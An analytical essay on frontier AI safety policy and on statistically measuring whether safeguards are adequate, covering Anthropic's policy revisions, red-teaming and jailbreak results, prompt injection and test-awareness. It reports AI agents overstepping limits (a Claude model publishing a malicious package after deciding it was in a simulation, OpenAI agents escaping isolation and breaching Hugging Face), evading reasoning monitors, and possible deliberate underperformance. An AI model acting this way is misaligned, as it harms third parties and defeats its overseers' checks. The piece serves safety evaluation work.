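Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It kept the term ASL for safeguards already in place, such as its "ASL-3 protections", but stopped using levels to set future requirements. It had found lists of specific controls "overly rigid". Such details also go out of date quickly. The 2024 plan's example of monitoring used Claude 3 Haiku for the first scan and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the closer look, and Anthropic had replaced both models within a couple of years.

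The policy has replaced the list with a description of an argument that a developer should be able to make and the kinds of attacker that argument should cover. The table summarizes three of the four thresholds in version 3.4, leaving out the one for misaligned models in high-stakes settings. RAND, an American research organization, grades the security of model weights from SL1 to SL5.

| What a model can do | What Anthropic plans to do | What Anthropic recommends for the whole industry |
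|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model |
| Replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and propose ways for governments to detect such threats | The same argument, but covering well-funded attackers, probably with security near SL4 |
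| Automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it | Research better security, log and check all critical AI development, test the models' alignment, and improve its search for jailbreaks | An argument covering attackers backed by leading states, malicious employees up to the chief executive, and the models' own goals |

The right-hand column describes the results that safeguards need to achieve, and the middle column describes the safeguards Anthropic intends to apply. For known weapons, Anthropic expects its measures to meet the recommendation, though it can't guarantee this. For automated research, it expects to lead the industry but won't guarantee how safe such advanced AI would be. The gap between what Anthropic thinks is necessary and what it promises is therefore widest for automated research, which is also the most dangerous case.

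Under the earlier policy there was no such gap on paper, because Anthropic had promised to reduce the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. Anthropic says it gave up this promise because its evidence on thresholds was ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company could hardly meet the highest requirements alone. RAND considers SL5, which would stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible". Anthropic also argues that if it stopped and less careful companies continued, the world might become more dangerous.

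Part of the promise remains. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead of everyone else with a highly capable model, it will delay development as needed until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained. It makes a similar promise for when all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards. Both promises depend on what Anthropic can learn about other companies, and it admits it will often lack that information.

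The new approach is also harder to check, because inspectors may disagree about whether an argument is strong. It is easier for them to check a specific safeguard, such as whether two people must authorize access to the weights. Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

### Anthropic meets its threshold for automated research

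Anthropic has had the most trouble with the threshold for automated AI research. It added the threshold in October 2024, split it in March 2025, rewrote it in February 2026, and revised it again in April and July. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of the two thresholds then in force. It admitted that ruling out a crossing was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it liked.

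Under version 3.4, Anthropic can meet the threshold if it has models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It can also meet the threshold if it comes to "observe or expect" AI progress at double the earlier rate, with automation a plausible cause and further acceleration likely. Double the rate means two years' progress in one. For example, if computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, a model's effective scale grows 9 times in that year, and at double the rate it would grow 9 × 9 = 81 times.

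Anthropic's August Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which had access to a private version, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. On November 6, however, Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, concluded from the public evidence that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

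Four days later, Anthropic told American financial regulators that it had met the threshold. According to Zinner, the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before it told regulators, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this judgment. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy.

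Acting on a forecast makes sense here. Faster progress shows up in test results only after the research has happened, so a company that waited for proof would act late. Anthropic acknowledged in its filings that at least once it had noticed an acceleration only after it had happened.

It is hard to say what meeting the threshold changed. No new safety level took effect, because there were none left to activate. Anthropic had already begun some of the plans it had attached to the threshold, and it told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications". The policy also requires outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report if the report covers a model that crosses the threshold, but Anthropic had not said that any existing model did. On December 2 its policy page still listed version 3.4 as current. Anthropic based its November 30 release pause on a judgement about its classifiers,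 not on a safety level.

### Patient, doctor and supplier

In asthma care, GINA defines severity, a doctor decides how much treatment the patient needs, a drug company supplies it, and the patient puts up with the cost and side effects. Anthropic fills all four roles for its own models. It writes the thresholds, judges whether a model has crossed them, builds the classifiers, and loses money when safeguards delay a release.

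These roles normally check one another. A drug company would like more patients to count as severe because it would sell more medicine, while patients would often prefer to take less. A developer supplies its own safeguards, so it earns little directly from needing more of them and mostly benefits commercially from finding that fewer are enough. Wanting a good reputation for safety gives it a reason to use more, but a less reliable one. An under-protected model would also mostly harm people with no connection to the developer, whereas a patient who takes too little medicine gets ill themselves.

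A subtler problem is that Anthropic both rates the risk and supplies the safeguards. A doctor who also ran the only pharmacy and stocked nothing stronger than Step 3 treatment might come to believe that few patients needed Step 4. Anthropic saw this danger, and writes that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to make compliance easy, but refused because this "would undermine the intended spirit" of the policy. It deserves credit for keeping the demanding requirements in print, but it turned them into recommendations, so what the company was bound to do still depended on what was feasible.

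The critics are therefore right about Anthropic's promises, but less clearly about its assessments of danger. A company that adjusted its findings to suit itself would not have put Opus 4 under ASL-3 without proof that the model needed it, or announced while preparing to sell shares that it had met its most serious threshold. By then, however, the announcement committed Anthropic to much less than a similar finding might have under the earlier policy. It was easier to be candid because crossing the threshold didn't oblige the company to stop.

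Mowshowitz expects this pattern from any leading developer. He expects a company to change or otherwise ignore a threshold when a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even if it technically hasn't. He wants companies to honour thresholds even when they think a case shouldn't count. This would sometimes waste effort, as ASL-3 might have done for the early autonomy threshold, but outsiders can't rely much on a commitment that a company can cancel whenever it seems unnecessary.

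A better rule would let Anthropic raise a requirement on its own authority but require the agreement of someone outside the company to lower one. At present, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. The trust has more influence than consultation alone would give it, because it generally has the power to elect and remove the directors who will make up a majority of the board (Anthropic, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). But it doesn't approve the changes itself, and the directors also have to consider the shareholders.

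Outside reviewers would need to see the evidence and be free to discuss it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. That worry is legitimate, since publishing the details could increase the risk METR was assessing. A regulator with the right to see the evidence in confidence could make a binding decision without publishing it.

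Anthropic writes in its policy that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough. Amodei has since proposed laws requiring risk assessments, audits, and evaluators who work inside AI companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. They can tell the company or the public that a safeguard is too weak, but under the present policy the chief executive and the responsible officer still make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate.

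## Whether the safeguards a model needs can be measured before harm occurs

Doctors can grade asthma by the treatment it needs because attacks are common and patients usually recover from them. With a hundred patients who average one attack a year, researchers can study about a hundred attacks a year, and a doctor can change one patient's dose and watch the result for a few months. AI developers can't do the same with catastrophes, because a developer that reduced its safeguards until one happened would find out too late which safeguards the model needed.

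Waiting for catastrophes also takes far too long. If severe events happen at random at a steady rate, then after t years without one, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate is about 3/t a year. The tolerable level for the invented model in the earlier tables is 0.0001 severe events a year, so its developer would need about 30,000 years without one to show that S₃ was enough. With S₂, which leaves twenty times the tolerable risk, the first severe event would take 500 years on average. The developer therefore has to count something that happens much more often than catastrophes and whose frequency rises and falls with their likelihood.

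### Misuse in real conversations

For an AI model, real attempts at misuse are the closest thing to a patient's symptoms. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation just after it replies. On Claude Fable 5, the system flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 percent. Anthropic has used the system since June and has found large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

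Even a 1 percent error rate produces many false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose 100 conversations in a million are harmful. At these rates, Claude would flag 78 of them and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. The system also can't count misuse that it doesn't recognize. It is more useful for detecting changes. If harmful requests are answered twice as often after an update, the safeguards have probably become weaker.

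Developers can't rely on victims to report harm either. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company managed to reach two of the three organizations that its models had broken into during tests, and neither had noticed the break-in.

### How many clean trials are enough

Testers can also simulate attacks and count how many get through. Suppose a set of safeguards fails on a fraction p of attempts. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

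> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
>
> p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The true rate may be much lower than the bound, or even zero.

The invented model needs a 500-fold reduction in risk. If every failure is equally dangerous, its safeguards can fail no more than once in 500 attempts, and 1,500 trials without a failure would support that. Testers could reject S₂ much sooner. It fails once in 25 attempts, so they would almost certainly see a failure in the first hundred.

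S₃ is harder to approve. It fails once in 625 attempts, which is good enough, but it would have only about a 9 percent chance of completing 1,500 trials without a failure. Testers could allow a few failures and run more trials, but they would need tens of thousands to distinguish one failure in 625 from one in 500 with reasonable confidence. Testing will therefore usually fail to prove that barely adequate safeguards are adequate, and a cautious developer may rate the model 4 when it needs only S₃.

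The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Testers learn little more from a thousand rewordings of one prompt than from the first version. In Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs, Claude broke into real systems in six, or about one in 23,500. Someone who checked 300 runs at random would have had about a 1 percent chance of finding any of them. But four of the six came from the same scenario, so the failures depended heavily on how testers had set up that exercise. The average rate is therefore a poor guide to how often Claude would fail in a different one.

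AI agents can also make trials dependent by communicating. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents communicated and collaborated before they attacked Hugging Face in July. If one agent finds a way past a safeguard and tells the others, a thousand runs may provide no more evidence than a single trial.

### Attackers who keep trying

When a model refuses a prompt, an attacker learns from the refusal and tries something else, so a failure rate measured on a fixed list of prompts can be badly misleading.

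Astra's refusal rate in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests was 91.5 percent, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the system card, the company's jailbreak tests measure only the model's own refusals, with the production classifiers switched off, so they understate the protection in the public service.

Still, 8.5 percent of these requests got through. If each attempt had that chance independently, an attacker would have a 36 percent chance of at least one success in five attempts and an 83 percent chance in twenty. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, the chance would be 93 percent in five attempts. Astra's refusals are an improvement, but without other safeguards they would only delay a persistent attacker.

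OpenAI therefore also tests its models against attackers that adjust their strategy over several turns. The model succeeds only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n attempts. Astra did better than earlier models here too, even though these attackers were quite different from those used in its training.

The way testers count can greatly affect how safe a model looks. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or document to take control of an agent that reads it. On OpenAI's own test, Astra resisted 99.79 percent of the time, averaged over single queries. Gray Swan, which develops automated attack tools, used 1,810 selected attacks and estimated the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts. That chance was 8.5 percent for Astra with its safeguards on and 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two tests used different attacks, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the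 second kind of figure is more relevant when an attacker can try 15 times.

*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) supports the distinction between fixed and adaptive attacks. It tested the models with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, and three other models judged each apparent success. Most attacks failed, and fixed ways of disguising a request almost never worked. Most of the successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's answers.

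Xander Davies, in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that testers had eventually found a universal jailbreak for every frontier model they examined, although developers had made this much harder. If that remains true, testers shouldn't expect a failure rate of zero. They can measure how much effort a successful attack takes, and a developer should report that effort with any claim that its safeguards held.

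### Anthropic's human and automated attackers

Anthropic has compared how much people and an AI system can find. Its *Previous goals* records that in February 2026 the company set a goal of "world-class internal red-teaming", meaning it would attack its own safeguards as well as the best outsiders could. Until then it had relied partly on bug bounties, which pay people who find serious jailbreaks.

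On October 19, Anthropic announced that an automated system had met the goal. The company had run bounties against its biological weapons classifiers between April 20 and September 11. It gave the automated system the same eight questions and three generations of classifiers, for 24 combinations in all. The system found a more serious jailbreak than the best human one in 23 combinations and matched it in the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks to months for the bounties.

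Zhidongxi's *Anthropic's New AI Red-Teamer Is Here* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, describes the system, called Anvil, as many Claude sessions working in parallel. It also reports that people in one bounty spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a serious jailbreak for one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three others. From that result alone, a developer might have wrongly concluded that its classifiers protected the other questions fairly well.

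Anthropic made two similar comparisons outside biology. In the second, the attackers tried to extract reasoning that Claude keeps hidden from users.

| Test | Outside experts | Anvil |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack tasks on protected models, 24 combinations | Tried 22 and reported success in 11 | Succeeded in all 24, each within 0.5 to 3.5 hours |
| Requests sent before the first substantial leak of hidden reasoning | About 102,200 | 435 |

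Anthropic accepted only two of the experts' 11 cyber successes because the experts had used a second, less protected model for part of the work in the other nine. That rule makes sense for measuring one model's safeguards, but a criminal can also use two models, so the nine rejected attacks still matter for estimating the remaining risk.

Anvil also misses some attacks. When Claude sorted samples of the attacks into 54 kinds of strategy, people and Anvil had both used 30, only people had used 18, and only Anvil had used six. Anvil's own strategies were more effective on average, but a developer that stopped using human testers would miss the third of strategies that only people had used. The result calls for some caution because Anthropic set the goal and judged its own success, although it doesn't make Anthropic's classifiers look good.

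The most useful figures for a rating may be measures of effort. Without safeguards, Anvil usually needed 100 to 1,000 messages to complete a cyberattack task. With them, it needed 1,000 to 10,000, and the largest increase was 28-fold. Like a patient's lung function, the number of messages changes with treatment, and testers can measure it before anyone gets hurt. But a 28-fold increase doesn't necessarily cut the risk by the same factor, because a well-funded group could send the extra messages, though monitors would have more chances to notice.

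Anthropic could check its hidden-reasoning tests against real use, because people try to extract this reasoning often enough for it to measure their success rate. As Anthropic improved its classifiers, the share they missed from a fixed set of test attacks fell from 31.5 to 0.4 percent. The success rate of real extraction attempts fell from 18.6 to 8.1 percent on Claude Opus 5, and from 33.8 percent to zero on Claude Fable 5.1. The measures improved together, which is encouraging, although Anthropic made other changes during the same period. But someone who knew only the 0.4 percent figure would have greatly underestimated how often real attempts on Opus 5 succeeded. Nobody can make the same comparison for biological weapons, because there are too few real attacks.

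The results will also go out of date, because Anvil generally succeeds more often when a stronger Claude model runs it. Classifiers that withstand it this year may fail once a stronger model is available. Criminals couldn't easily copy the method with a public Claude model, since the attacking model's own safeguards blocked up to 97 percent of the sessions when Anthropic left them on. Criminals might do better with a downloadable model that had no safeguards.

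### Models that recognize a test

A model may behave differently because it is being tested, a problem doctors don't have when they measure a patient's lungs. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its August Risk Report that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes. If a model is more careful when it thinks it is being tested, 30,000 clean trials may be evidence only of how it behaves in tests.

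In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 was working on a hacking exercise that was connected to the internet without the testers' knowledge. It considered publishing a malicious software package and reasoned that on the real internet this would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution." It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation and published the package. Its mistaken belief that it was in a test made it less careful. A model could therefore behave worse in tests than in use, or better, and testers may not know which.

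OpenAI tries to reduce the problem by using real tasks, which should be harder for a model to recognize as tests. It simulated Astra's responses to more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff and looked for misbehaviour. Astra received about 53 percent fewer of the more serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says the results are a better guide to risk inside the company than outside it. They also depend on monitors that read the model's reasoning, and Astra can sometimes evade those monitors.

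### Stepping safeguards down

Tests like these can support the claim that S₃ is enough, but someone has to test S₂ to find out whether S₃ is excessive. A doctor makes a similar check by reducing an asthma patient's dose after months of good control, with a plan for returning to the old dose. Unless AI developers have some equivalent, they will tend to add safeguards after each scare and rarely remove any. Security researchers would then lose access to useful tools because of safeguards the model doesn't need.

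But removing safeguards to measure a model can cause the harm the safeguards are meant to prevent. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were running without their production safeguards, and they escaped their isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. Anthropic had also turned off its usual classifiers and monitoring in the tests that led to its three incidents. The package that Mythos 5 published was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case, in which the UK's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access without cyber safeguards and the model took unauthorized actions.

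Anthropic claims that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what its models did. OpenAI, citing later tests, claims the same about the Hugging Face break-in. Both claims are plausible, especially Anthropic's, since its models mostly used basic techniques. OpenAI's is less certain because the agents never faced those safeguards. They were persistent enough to find a new flaw in their isolation, so they might have looked for one in the safeguards too. Repeating a known attack is much like testing with a fixed list of prompts.

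When testers turn off a model's refusals, classifiers and any monitoring that can block its actions, isolation is the only safeguard left to contain it. They should therefore strengthen the isolation before turning these off, and keep monitoring the test even if the monitors don't intervene.

A developer can try a lighter set of safeguards on a public service more safely by leaving S₃ in control and recording what S₂ alone would have stopped. OpenAI used a related arrangement in one of its hacking tests, where the safeguards monitored the model but didn't block it. If S₂ would have missed many of the dangerous requests that S₃ caught, it is too weak, and the developer has learned this without exposing anyone to the added risk. A good result is less conclusive, because an attacker whom S₃ stops may give up or change tactics, and the record can't show what the same person would have done against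 S₂. The method also can't test isolation or user vetting.

Developers can also reduce safeguards for a small group. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that Anthropic is expanding a programme in which vetted security professionals use its strongest models with fewer safeguards. Developers can use this to learn how much legitimate work the safeguards were blocking and whether the model oversteps its instructions, but not what criminals would do, because the vetting is meant to exclude them.

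Anthropic's accidental removal of its biological classifiers has the same limitation as evidence. The Next Web puts the number of unprotected exchanges with contractors at 133 million. If none had been harmful, the upper bound on the rate of harmful exchanges would be about one in 44 million, but that result would apply only to people Anthropic was paying to talk to its models. Nobody was watching for problems as a doctor would, because nobody knew that the classifiers were off.

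Developers who deliberately reduce a model's safeguards should remove one at a time, for a small share of users, and decide beforehand what result would make them restore it. This is reasonable when the likely harm is limited and reversible, as with spam or minor fraud, but not for biological weapons, because a single failure could kill thousands of people who never agreed to the experiment. For such dangers, developers will have to rely on simulated attacks and accept that some safeguards may be stronger than necessary.

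### From a provisional rating to a confirmed one

A developer could combine these methods in four steps.

1. **Give the model a provisional rating based on its capabilities.** Testers draw out the model's full ability in isolation, and the developer assigns the highest rating it can't rule out for the intended use.
2. **Apply the safeguards for that rating.** The developer checks that they are running for every group of users, including staff and contractors.
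3. **Test whether the risk is under control.** People and automated systems attack the safeguards with a budget of time and attempts fixed in advance. The developer also looks at misuse in real traffic, once there is any.
4. **Confirm or revise the rating.** If too many attacks succeed, the developer raises the rating at once and restricts the model. If the safeguards hold, it tests the next lighter set in simulation.

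To confirm that the invented model has a rating of 3, testers must show that S₂ is too weak and that S₃ is strong enough. Showing that S₂ is too weak is fairly easy. If testers break through it in four of 100 realistic attempts, its failure rate is almost certainly far above the limit of one in 500, and the tests have endangered nobody outside the laboratory. Whether S₃ is strong enough will always be less certain, because a better attacker may succeed where earlier ones failed. Testers can therefore state firmly that the rating is at least 3, but if they report that it is no more than 3, they should date that finding and describe the attackers who failed.

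OpenAI's handling of Astra covers the first three steps, and Anthropic's handling of Claude Opus 4 also began with a provisional rating. However, the rating OpenAI confirmed on September 1 was for Astra's capability. OpenAI also judged the safeguards sufficient, but it has not published a test of whether lighter ones would have been enough.

### Evidence for lowering a rating

Better evidence about capability is one good reason to lower a provisional rating. A developer may have given a model a high rating because quick tests couldn't rule out that it would help someone make a weapon. If a careful laboratory trial then finds that people do no better with the model than without it, the developer can lower the rating. The testers would have to show that they had drawn out the model's full ability, since a model that underperforms on purpose would produce the same result.

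A developer could also lower the rating if a lighter set of safeguards withstood the strongest available attackers. Some of those attackers should come from outside the company, and all should have at least as much time and computing power as the criminals or states in the threat model. The number of trials without a successful attack has to match the risk reduction the model needs, so 300 would be too few for a 500-fold reduction. Records of what the lighter set would have stopped in real traffic should agree with the simulations. If testers find a jailbreak and the developer repairs it, the next round needs new attacks, because blocking the old ones shows only that the repair worked.

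A clean record under S₃ is not evidence that S₂ would be sufficient, and a high refusal rate on old prompts is not enough evidence. When the evidence is mixed, the developer should keep the higher rating and state what result would lead it to change the rating. Otherwise a provisional rating can last indefinitely without anyone trying to resolve it.

### When the next model arrives first

This takes time, and a model may be out of date before the developer finishes. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 2026, and by December 1 the UK's AI Security Institute had published results for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. In that time, a doctor who waits three months before reducing a patient's dose would only just have been ready to begin reducing it.

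Delay also has drawbacks. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Besides the two-week pause in some training, many other projects had to wait for staff to move them to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment projects first, which was sensible because a pause that also stops safety research can postpone the work needed to end the pause. The largest training run resumed on August 28. Delay keeps a model from people outside the company who would use it to repair software, and attackers may meanwhile get similar abilities from someone else.

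Automated attacks can make safeguards faster to test. Anthropic built a library of 79 test sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that had worked before. Using the library cut one evaluation from about a day to three hours and still ranked versions of the classifiers in the same order. But attackers may spend months looking for weaknesses after a release, and a developer can't learn what they will find from a three-hour test.

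Some evidence can carry over from one model to the next. If several models use the same classifiers, a jailbreak that works on one is evidence that the others are vulnerable too. Evidence that safeguards worked on an earlier model carries over less well, because a more capable model can give an attacker more help after a single failure and may be better at evading its monitors. A new model should therefore start with at least its predecessor's rating and get a lower one only after its own tests.

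Developers that replace their models every few months will probably have mostly provisional ratings, many of them higher than necessary. They can reduce the drawbacks by releasing a model in stages, as OpenAI did with Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. A small group of trusted users can start using the model while testers continue attacking the safeguards, and the developer can give more people access as the evidence improves.
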